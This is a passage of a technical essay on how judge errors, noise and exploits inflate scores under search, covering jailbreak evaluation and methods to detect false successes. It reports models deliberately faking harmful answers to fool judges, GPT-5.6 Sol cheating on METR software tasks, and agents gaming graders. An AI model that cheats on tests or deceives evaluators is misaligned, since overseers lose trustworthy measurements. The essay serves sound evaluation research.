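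This kind of error fits neither explanation well. It isn't an exploit, because a search can't learn to repeat it, and it isn't purely regressional, because it is related to true value. It could arise in practice if, for instance, a judge scores clear answers consistently and incoherent ones erratically.

Kwa and colleagues give another example in which the error depends on true value. True value is normal with mean 0, and the error is normal when true value lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Under strong selection, true value tends to 1, not to 0 as they state. This is because extreme scores come almost entirely from the outputs with noisy grades, and among those, the ones with true value near 1 need the least error to score that high. The example still supports their broader point that light-tailed, unbiased error doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement.

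When the judge's error depends on the true value of the output, there is no general lower limit on the expected true value of the selected outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value falls towards minus infinity. An evaluator who checked only the mean and variance of the error at each level of true value would not detect the problem.

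Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when true value and error are jointly normal. This relies on their condition that true value has a larger variance than the error. Their formula for the expected true value above a score threshold $m$ is approximately

$$E[V \mid S > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ is the variance of true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. If the error variance is large enough for $c$ to be below $-a$, the fraction is negative, and selection lowers true value from the start. The judge would then, on average, give better outputs lower scores.

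In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly on outputs of low true value, and true value falls to its minimum. They report that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is correct as the score threshold rises but not as the search budget rises. Their formulas imply that the top $1/n$ of outputs by score have an expected true value of roughly $1/n$ for large $n$, however heavy the tail is.

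A simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows that such noise can closely resemble an exploit. A safety filter wrongly accepts a class of unsafe outputs that makes up 1% of all candidates, and the reward errors on that class have a heavier tail than those on safe outputs. As the budget grows from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected outputs that are unsafe rises from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.786 to 0.200. The individual errors are random, but the overrated class stays the same, so an adaptive search could learn to produce outputs from it.

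### A judge with a slightly wrong ideal

True value can also peak without noise or a distinct flaw. Suppose the outputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right answer is 1, but the judge gives higher scores to numbers closer to 2. The expected squared error of a single draw is 2. With about six draws, the number closest to 2 is often near 1, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.4. With thousands of draws, the top-scoring number is almost exactly 2, and the error rises to about 1.

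In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) analyse a model of this kind, where a linear rule gives the right answer and the judge uses a different rule. More samples always help when the two rules are close, but if they are far enough apart, there is a finite best number of samples, $k$.

Their general version covers any distribution of outputs. The search picks among $k$ outputs at random, favouring high scores, and a temperature $T$ controls how strongly it does so (a lower temperature comes closer to best-of-n). Let $\ell$ be an output's loss, which is low when true quality is high, $r$ its judge score, and $\bar\ell$ and $\bar r$ their averages. At high temperatures the expected loss is approximately

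$$\bar\ell + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)}{T} + \frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{2k^2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, (r-\bar r)^2)}{T^2}$$

The first covariance is negative if higher scores generally go with better outputs, and its term then makes extra samples helpful. The second covariance is positive if bad outputs tend to get scores far from the average in either direction. Its term is zero at $k = 2$ and builds up later than the first term, so extra samples can help at first and then do harm.

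Halder and Pehlevan also had Llama-3-8B answer grade-school maths problems and used Mistral-7B with a simple prompt as the judge. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples. When they used a much better judge that checks each step of the reasoning, the error rate fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. They call the agreement with their theory qualitative. The experiment doesn't show that a smooth mismatch caused the peak, since an exploit or noisier scores on wrong answers could also have caused it.

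A smooth mismatch is an exploit in the broad sense, because a search can learn to push the preferred feature too far, but it produces no sudden bend in the judge scores. In the numerical example, the winner's score rises smoothly towards its maximum while true quality rises and then falls.

### Capped scores and many small exploits

A cap on the judge's scores flattens both curves. Suppose the judge in the running example reports every score above 60 as 60, which affects 2.3% of outputs. In a search over 1,000 outputs, about 23 tie for first place and the evaluator picks one at random. The chosen output has an expected true value of 55.2, and adding more candidates doesn't change this. Without the cap, the winner's expected true value would be higher, at 60.7, but its score would be inflated by 11.7 points instead of 4.8.

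The cap would also hide the exploit. Outputs with the exploit would score 60 too, but they would make up only about 4% of the tied outputs. The winner's expected true value would be 54.1, with no bend in the score and hardly any fall in true value. Conversely, a score curve that rises and then flattens near the top of the scale may result from ties among good outputs or from an exploit that nearly every search finds. A pass/fail judge is the extreme case, because every accepted output ties for first place.

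The bend can also disappear without a cap. A judge may have many exploits, with those that inflate scores more being rarer, so each increase in budget finds slightly more overrated outputs. Suppose scores in the running example have the usual normal distribution, but every output that scores above 65 does so through an exploit and is worth only 30. The judge-score curve is then identical to the noise-only curve at every budget. However, 99.8% of searches over 1,000 outputs select an exploit, and the winner is worth about 30 instead of 60.7.

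### When only judge scores are recorded

In best-of-n, the expected top judge score at any n depends only on the distribution of scores among randomly sampled outputs. The judge-score curve therefore adds no information beyond a large enough histogram of those scores, and the histogram can't show how much of each score reflects actual quality.

The judge scores may even bend because the judge correctly recognizes a rare success. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 scores 95 because it is worth 95. The score curve still matches the one in the table, reaching 86.7 at n = 1,000, but the expected true value there is 82.4. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator is looking for this kind of rare success, so dismissing the bend as an exploit could be a worse mistake than accepting an inflated score.

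Real data also suggest that scores alone are not enough. Gui and colleagues tested which measurements predict where limiting the search budget would improve accuracy, rating each on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The spread of the highest scores, which can be computed without correct answers, reached only 0.355. Two measurements that require knowing which outputs are correct did much better. The average accuracy of the top-scoring outputs compared with that of all outputs reached 0.983, and the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly reached 0.972. Limiting the search budget would have improved accuracy in only nine of the 130 cases, and eight of those came from the same programming task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

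Adaptive search gives slightly more information. If the scores of a whole batch surge after one high-scoring output appears, misfires are an unlikely cause. But rewritten outputs can inherit real improvements as well as exploits, and the surge doesn't show which of the two raised the scores, which is what the evaluator most needs to know.

The winners' true values quickly separate the three versions of the example. At n = 10,000, the judge score is 95 in every version, but the winner's true value is 95 if the success is real, about 40 on average if the judge misfired, and 30 if the search found the exploit. Checking one winner is usually enough to recognise a real success. Telling misfires from the exploit by true value alone takes about ten searches, and it would be impossible if exploit outputs were of average quality.

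## What have searches for harmful or dangerous model behaviour shown about false successes?

In jailbreak testing, evaluators search for a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Automated judges have counted many failed attempts as successes, and in some tests they did so for most of the requests. The judge usually gives each response a pass/fail verdict instead of a number. The evaluator reports an attack success rate, often defined as the share of requests for which at least one of K attempts passes, where K is the search budget per request.

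### How false successes add up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a certain request, and the judge wrongly passes each response with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

With $f$ = 2% and $K$ = 100, the chance is about 87%, so a judge that correctly classifies 98% of failed responses would report that success rate for an attack that never works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, in which a false-positive rate of 1% and 50 attempts produce a false success on 39.5% of requests.

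This is the earlier discovery formula with $f$ in place of $p$. It gives the same result whether the judge erred by chance or the response contained an exploit, so finding that false successes increase with K doesn't show which explanation is right.

The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every request. Suppose instead that all the false positives come from 10% of the requests, where the judge wrongly passes 20% of responses. The average false-positive rate is still 2%, but at most 10% of requests can have a false success.

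| Attempts per request (K) | Errors spread evenly | Errors on 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

For a given average rate, an even spread produces the most false successes, because the formula is concave in $f$. An evaluator who knows only the average can therefore calculate an upper limit on the false share, but not the share itself. The right-hand column also shows that a success rate can level off even when every success is false.

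Real successes accumulate in the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under many settings of Meta's Llama 2 models. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature.

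This happened because higher temperatures moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one. A request with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. The average success rate per attempt barely changed because other requests became less likely to succeed.

A success rate measured over many attempts therefore can't be compared with one measured on a single attempt, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in an earlier study, which reported 89% for its own method, with 392 attempts per request, and 31% for a rival method with one attempt.

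### Noise in the verdict

Some false successes come from the judge's own randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested this by counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts, instead of the usual one. They used four attack methods, five open models and two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, so that its verdicts no longer varied, success rates no longer fell.

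Per-call noise explains this result, so it is a regressional case.

The fall probably overstates the inflation, though, because requiring ten harmful verdicts also removes real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 97% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 74% of the time. A verdict can also still be wrong at a temperature of 0. The experiment used only ten prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

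### False successes that people have checked

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence about errors that don't go away on regrading. People rated 6,642 responses from four open models on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant with a harmful request), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The responses came from five attack methods applied to 100 requests. One method, Best-of-N, randomly changed characters in each request and collected up to 10,000 responses per request.

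In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. Multiplying each method's rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people also rated harmful, moved Best-of-N to last place. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes this to "implicit judge hacking", in which repeated sampling accumulates false positives without anyone seeking them.

The drop to last place may be too severe. Multiplying by precision is correct when the judge has accepted one response per request, but Best-of-N can produce many accepted responses. If 30% of accepted responses are truly harmful and errors are independent, the chance of at least one real success rises from 30% for a request with one accepted response to 83% for a request with five.

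To save effort, the researchers labelled only responses that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had accepted. They could therefore measure its precision but not its false-positive rate, which also requires knowing how many failed responses it correctly rejected. The overall precision is unclear too, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones but gives percentages that fit the reverse. The share of accepted responses that were false successes is 78% if the counts are right and 22% if the percentages are.

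Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This result overstates the judges' weakness, because one judge had already passed every response in the subset, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

When all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining judge was right much less often than usual. Random errors by separate judges wouldn't overlap like this, so something in the responses must have caused many of the mistakes. This favours the adversarial explanation in the broad sense that blind sampling reached outputs that judges systematically misread. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the study doesn't identify which features misled the judges or test whether a search could reproduce them.

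One of the other methods, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's feedback to improve its prompts, so it seems more likely to amplify an exploit. Yet the researchers found no consistent rise in judge scores as the attacks progressed, and no clear change in how harmful people found the responses. All the responses had passed the first judge, and this selection may have hidden a trend. The experiment is evidence that judges err on this method's outputs, but not that its optimisation amplified an exploit.

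### Choosing the method that the judge misreads

A search that compares attack methods can also select for a judge's errors. Nguyen and colleagues applied eight methods to 50 harmful requests on three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They judged success in three ways. Keyword matching passes any response that contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B assesses whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

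The table gives the success rates for three of the methods and the average for all eight, over the 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

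Translation ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give no harmful help.

No one who wrote or used the keyword list had to search for this weakness. Each method produces its own style of response, and the judge is too lenient on some styles and too strict on others. When an evaluator ranks the methods by score, the method with the largest error in its favour has an advantage, and here that method ranked first.

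We can roughly estimate how much this selection adds to the error by treating the Qwen3 judge's scores as the true values. Keyword matching then overrates the average method by 41.5 percentage points and its top-ranked method by 93.3, so selecting the top-ranked method accounts for the other 51.8 points. The classifier overrates its top-ranked method by 60 points, even though it underrates the average method by 6.8.

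Luck is a poor explanation for gaps this large, because the standard error of a success rate over 150 cases is at most about 4 points if the cases are independent. Responses that only translate the request also differ from real compliance in a way that would recur on new requests, so an adaptive search could learn to produce more of them. The adversarial explanation fits in the broad sense, even though the "search" was a choice among eight existing methods.

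The study's main weakness is that nobody independently labelled the responses. The Qwen3 judge could also be wrong, and nobody had validated it for this purpose. It isn't always stricter than the classifier. For fictional scenarios, the Qwen3 judge gave a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier gave 0%. Without reference labels, we can't tell which was right. The manual review supports the Qwen3 judge's low score for translation, but it covered only one model and only responses that a separate scoring model had selected.

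### A hundred repeats of the same request

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2 without an attack, 100 times each. Keyword matching found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. When the model had answered each unchanged request only once, all three had reported 0%.

A check on single responses would therefore have shown no constant bias. The two keyword-matching results are consistent with a small error rate. If each response independently had a 4% chance of passing, there would be a 13% chance that none of 50 single responses passed, and a 43% chance that all 50 requests passed at least once in 100 attempts each.

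Some of the successes were probably real. A manual inspection put the true success rate at about 42% of requests, close to the Qwen3 judge's 50%. If that estimate is right, keyword matching overstated the rate by about 58 points and the Qwen3 judge by about 8. Nguyen and colleagues describe the inspection as informal and subjective, so the 8-point difference is too small to interpret.

The much larger error in keyword matching is persistent, because the rule always gives the same verdict on the same text. Some of the responses it passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. These false successes therefore came from blind sampling reaching a recurring flaw, not from random verdicts. The data don't show which explanation applies to the Qwen3 judge, because nobody graded the responses repeatedly or labelled them individually.

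The number and arrangement of attempts also changed which method looked better. On Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests initially beat fictional scenarios by 64% to 32% under the Qwen3 judge. When both could produce at most five responses per request, fictional scenarios won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the reversal doesn't measure the effect of the response limit alone.

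### Why the same judge doesn't make a comparison fair

Using one judge for every method seems to make a comparison fair, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the judge's error rates can differ between methods. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate and $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts. For single attempts, the expected reported rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

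Two methods with the same $\alpha$ will generally have different reported rates if $t$ or $f$ differs between them, even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply false-positive rates of 16% and 30%.

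Repeated attempts can make the distortion much worse. Suppose two attack methods never succeed, but the judge wrongly passes 0.5% of one method's responses and 3% of the other's. The two methods would look almost the same on single attempts. With 50 attempts per request and errors spread evenly, their reported success rates would be 22% and 78%.

Chouldechova and colleagues support the premise with cases from other studies. One team found that its judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another found that judges tend to accept responses with invented content. Attacks that confuse a model with strings of nonsense may produce more of these responses and so have a higher false-positive rate.

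The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. With a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

These cases show that it's unsafe to assume equal error rates, but they don't measure each method's false-positive rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closer. On responses to direct requests, with no attack, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Judge accuracy also varied between attack methods. An evaluator can claim that one method is more effective only if they know the error rates for each method and model, or if the difference in success rates is too large for plausible errors to explain.

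Some apparent successes are false because of the choice of requests, not because of an error by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier benchmark had labelled as prohibited political activity. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering seven arguably would, and answering the other two clearly would not. Even if a judge detected every answer correctly, the reported rate would still overstate the harm. Neither regressional nor adversarial Goodhart explains this error, which is present from the first attempt.

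### When the tested model produces the false success

The false successes described so far were by-products of sampling or of an attack method, but a model can also write answers that only appear harmful. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and let them choose whether to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Many models often chose to pretend, although others, including GPT-5, almost never did.

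The researchers then instructed the models to write such fakes and gave them to eight established judges. All eight accepted many of the fakes as harmful, and more capable models generally wrote more convincing ones. One fake answer described chemicals that don't exist, but it was specific and confident and contained no refusal, so a judge that can't check the chemistry could mistake it for a harmful answer.

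This fits the adversarial explanation in the narrow sense, because the model tailors its answer to mislead the person making the request. The answer also misleads the evaluator's judge. Such inflation may already be large at K = 1. It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary testing, because the first experiment described pretending as an option and the second asked the model to pretend.

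A dangerous-capability test from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on false successes of this kind. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

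| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

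METR's usual method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on, or too high if some cheating went undetected. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

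This evaluation scores tasks with automatic checks, such as tests that the model isn't supposed to see, rather than with a language-model judge, so the result doesn't measure how often such judges err. It does show that replacing the judge with an automatic check doesn't remove exploits. The adversarial explanation fits, and probably in the narrow sense, since METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. But intent is hard to establish from behaviour alone, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

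CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, searched its past evaluation records and found models that had obtained solutions improperly or gamed the grader. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that cheating can make its cybersecurity tests overstate a model's capabilities. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results.

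## Which checks on the top-scoring results tell noise from exploits?

Regrading the top results in several ways can usually separate noise from exploits. Per-call noise disappears when the same judge grades the output again. Persistent error remains when the same judge regrades, but disappears with a grader whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's. An exploit still inflates the score with any grader that has the same flaw. The table gives the average result of each check on the winner of a search over 1,000 outputs in the running example.

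| Who grades the winner | Noise only | Search found the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, during the search | 72.4 | 95 |
| The same judge again | 65.9 | 95 |
| A second judge without the flaw | 60.7 | 30 |
| A second judge with the same flaw | 60.7 | 95 |
| Experts | 60.7 | 30 |

In the noise-only column, regrading removes the 6.5 points of inflation from per-call noise. The other 5.2 points came from persistent error, and only a different grader removes them. With a real judge, the evaluator also has to subtract any constant bias.

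### Grading the same output again

Regrading takes the least work of these checks, since it needs only more calls to the judge. The evaluator should exclude the original score from the new average, because selection inflated only that score.

One regrading is weak evidence. In the noise-only case, the second score averages 65.9 with a standard deviation of 6 points, so it equals or beats the first about 14% of the time. Averaging 20 regradings reduces the standard error from per-call noise to 1 point, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* found diminishing returns beyond about 20.

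With a pass/fail judge, it helps to record which part of the verdict changes between runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, has two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, grade the same 52 submissions four times each. It compares the four runs on the overall grade, each pass decision and each rubric item. A submission passes only if every relevant item passes, so one unstable item can flip the verdict.

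A score can also fall because the judge has changed. The spurious 133-point decline in Sunkavalli's essay scores, for example, came from a newer version of the judge model. Rescoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five version changes in the study with a probability of at least 86%. An evaluator can check for such a change by regrading some unselected outputs along with the winner. If their average falls too, the judge has probably changed.

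A score that stays high on regrading is harder to interpret. If all the error in the running example were persistent, the winner would score 72.4 every time, even though its true value would still average 60.7 and there would be no exploit. Regrading alone therefore can't distinguish a persistent error in a single result from an exploit, or either of them from real quality.

Error that persists across regradings can easily be larger than error that varies between them. In Sunkavalli's essay data, judges' disagreements about particular essays made up 14.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated gradings made up 7.8%. Regrading would have removed only about a third of that combined error, because it averages out the differences between gradings but leaves each judge's bias in place. Much of the variation between gradings came from the temperature setting, so an evaluator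 who sets the temperature to zero gets steadier scores but learns less from regrading.

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings has the same limitation. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a vote makes the judge more accurate on cases it usually grades correctly and less accurate on cases it usually grades incorrectly. A majority vote over three independent gradings reduces a 10% chance of wrongly passing an output to 2.8%, but raises a 60% chance to 65%.

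### Generating fresh outputs from the winning configuration

The evaluator can also rerun the winning prompt, tools and settings and score the new outputs, which tests the configuration rather than the output that won.

After a blind search over a single configuration, the check can't distinguish the two explanations. Fresh outputs average about 40 in both versions of the running example, because only 1 in 1,000 contains the exploit. A low average also doesn't show that the winner is bad, since its true value in the noise-only case is 60.7.

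The check is more useful after an adaptive search. If the search kept a rewritten prompt because of one lucky output, the fresh scores fall back to that prompt's ordinary average. If the prompt reproduces the exploit 80% of the time, as in the earlier four-round example, the fresh scores average 84. A genuinely better prompt would also keep its high scores, so experts have to grade some of the fresh outputs. For the exploiting prompt, their grades would average 32.

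Nobody selected the fresh outputs by score, so lucky errors average out across them. Suppose the judge overrates these outputs by 52 points on average but had no such bias on outputs from the starting configuration. Picking lucky outputs can't explain that difference, so the judge must overrate something the new configuration produces repeatedly, which is an exploit in the broad sense.

### Using a second judge that the search never saw

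Garrabrant suggested a similar check when he first listed the four mechanisms. If a second proxy's errors are independent of the first's, you can search with the first and use the second to estimate the winner's true value. In the noise-only example, a second judge as noisy as the first would give the winner 60.7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. With the exploit, a second judge without the flaw would give the winner about 30, so rescoring even one winner is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

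The second judge must not be used to select outputs. If the evaluator has it score the top 30 outputs and reports the one it scores highest, that score has also been selected for being high and needs its own check.

Some gains pass this test. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program improved a research agent's prompt using scores from language-model judges. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.069 when scored by those judges and 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company. The gain therefore didn't depend on a preference peculiar to one company's models, although 12 tasks are too few to show that it was really larger under Claude's scoring.

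For programming tasks, the second proxy can be a set of tests that the model never saw. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by programming agents, found that these held-out tests were a decent first filter. On unambiguous problems, no clear cheat passed all of them. But some failures may have reflected gaps in the tests. Some agents also cheated without passing even the visible tests, so checking only apparent successes would miss them.

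### Why agreement between judges does not clear a result

A second judge's agreement is good evidence of a real success only if that judge would probably have rejected an exploit. Suppose the evaluator thinks a score of 95 is equally likely to be a real success or an exploit, and that the second judge always recognises a real success. If the second judge accepts 10% of exploits, its agreement raises the probability of a real success from 50% to 91%, but if it accepts 90% of them, the probability rises only to 53%. Exploits often transfer between judges, as Zhou's self-play experiment showed, so 53% may be closer to the truth.

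Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much agreement is worth on pairs of responses where the better one was known. They summarised a panel of $k$ judges by an effective number,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even stronger dependence in another panel. All nine of its judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

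Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time in Hossain and colleagues' main test, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open model was only about 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add more independent evidence than another strong one, though it also makes more mistakes. These figures come from ordinary responses. The winners of a search could show more dependence, because the search may select outputs on which the judges fail together.

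Judges that almost always agree can still make the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decide whether agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. They agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled some of the runs without seeing the verdicts. In the 23 cases where the judges agreed and the human label was clear, the human label matched theirs only 18 times. The audit targeted difficult cases, so this isn't an estimate of the judges' general accuracy.

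Separate training data doesn't guarantee separate errors either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed studies that use a statistical model to choose the best policy and then estimate its benefit. Some of them trained a second model on held-out data for the estimate. The paper shows that this can still produce spurious gains unless the models have the right form and are fitted without regularisation (smoothing to prevent overfitting). Showing that the first model is accurate, stable or well calibrated doesn't rule them out.

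A disagreement is more informative, but the second judge may have misunderstood a rare success, so experts have to settle such cases.

### Having experts grade across score bands

Experts should grade without knowing the judge's score or which output won, since either could influence them. They should also grade outputs that didn't win. If they grade only the top results and give them low marks, the evaluator can't tell whether the judge overrates top results in particular or overrates everything.

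Suppose experts grade all of the top 10 outputs out of 1,000, a random 10 of the next 90, and a random 10 of the remaining 900. If the judge's errors are only noise, it overrates the top band by about 10 points and the middle band by 6, and underrates the bottom band by just under 1. A constant bias would add the same amount in every band. An exploit would show up as a large gap between the judge's and the experts' scores on particular outputs at the top. These scores need to be compared one output at a time, because a single 65-point exploit among the top 10 raises that band's average gap only from about 10 points to 15.

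The same grades can also estimate the average true value of the whole pool, if the evaluator knows each output's probability of being graded. For output $i$, let $m_i$ be a prediction of its true value from the judge's score, $\varphi_i$ the probability that experts grade it, and $Y_i$ the expert grade. $R_i$ is 1 if they grade it and 0 otherwise. The estimate that Ameur and colleagues use is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

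In the example, the probabilities are 1, 1/9 and 1/90, so each graded output in the bottom band represents 90 outputs. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because $R_i/\varphi_i$ averages 1. This holds only if the sample is drawn at random and each prediction is made without using that output's own expert grade.

The usual shortcut is to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every system, but the rates can differ between systems, as the jailbreak comparisons showed. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the shortcut produced biases of up to 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random expert audits kept the bias below 0.003.

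Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes in the shortest runs but only 18 to 48% in the longest. Length may not have caused the drop, but error rates averaged over all the runs would be misleading for an agent whose runs are mostly long.

Expert grades contain errors too, and sorting by them can create a false pattern. Sunkavalli's judges seemed to overrate the weakest essays by 62 points and underrate the strongest by 216. Part of this would appear even with perfect judges, because human graders tend to have overrated the essays to which they gave unusually high grades. When Sunkavalli sorted essays by one human rater's grades and compared the judges with another rater, the pattern remained on two of four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. Sorting by the judge's score and then comparing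 it with independent expert grades avoids the problem.

The evaluator should also decide in advance how many outputs the experts will grade, because stopping as soon as the result looks decisive is another way of selecting a lucky outcome. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, evaluators recomputed a 95% confidence interval after every run, up to 3,000 times. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations. Wider intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%.

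### Looking for a shared feature and removing it

If experts find that the judge overrated several top results, the next step is to read those results and look for a common feature. Some exploits are easy to spot in the text. For example, one loop in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* opened every explanation with the same rigid preamble of the judge's preferred terms.

A feature shared by the top-scoring outputs may be an exploit, or it may be what makes them good. To find out which, the evaluator removes the feature, leaves the rest of the output unchanged and has the judge grade the result. In the running example, removing the exploit should lower the score from 95 to about 30 without changing the true value.

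Rewriting an output usually destroys a lucky error, so the score of a winner inflated only by noise could fall from 72.4 to about 60.7 whatever the edit removes. The evaluator therefore needs a control edit that rewords the output but keeps the suspected feature. If an exploit inflated the score, the inflation remains after the control edit and disappears when the feature is removed. With noise, the two edits have about the same effect.

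It's also hard to remove a feature cleanly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had language models rate edits from 1 to 10. When a model simply rewrote the text, the average rating was about 9.4 for adding a feature, but two raters gave averages of 8.0 and 8.4 for removing one. Using evidence about the feature to guide the edits raised the removal ratings above 9.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses automatic checks to reject bad edits. To test whether length is inflating a score, it shortens redundant text while keeping the main answer. At least 55% of the words or word fragments must overlap with the original, and in structured subjects such as maths, the edit must keep every number. If no edit passes, it makes no claim about the feature being tested. Such checks can't guarantee that an edit preserves quality, so experts should still compare a few edits with their originals.

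Adding the feature to ordinary outputs is a useful second test. Nobody selected those outputs for their scores, so their average isn't inflated by luck. If a suspected preamble raises that average from 40 to 95 and experts see no improvement, the evaluator has found an exploit and can reproduce it.

The reverse experiment is to damage a good output and see whether its score falls. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) introduced one known fault at a time into the work of research agents, such as a claim its source doesn't support. Two people checked that each fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. In each of the three main categories, every judge scored the original strictly higher in at most 55% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so a low figure often means that the judge gave both versions the same score, not that it scored the faulty one higher. If a fault doesn't change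 the score, a search for high-scoring outputs won't select against it.

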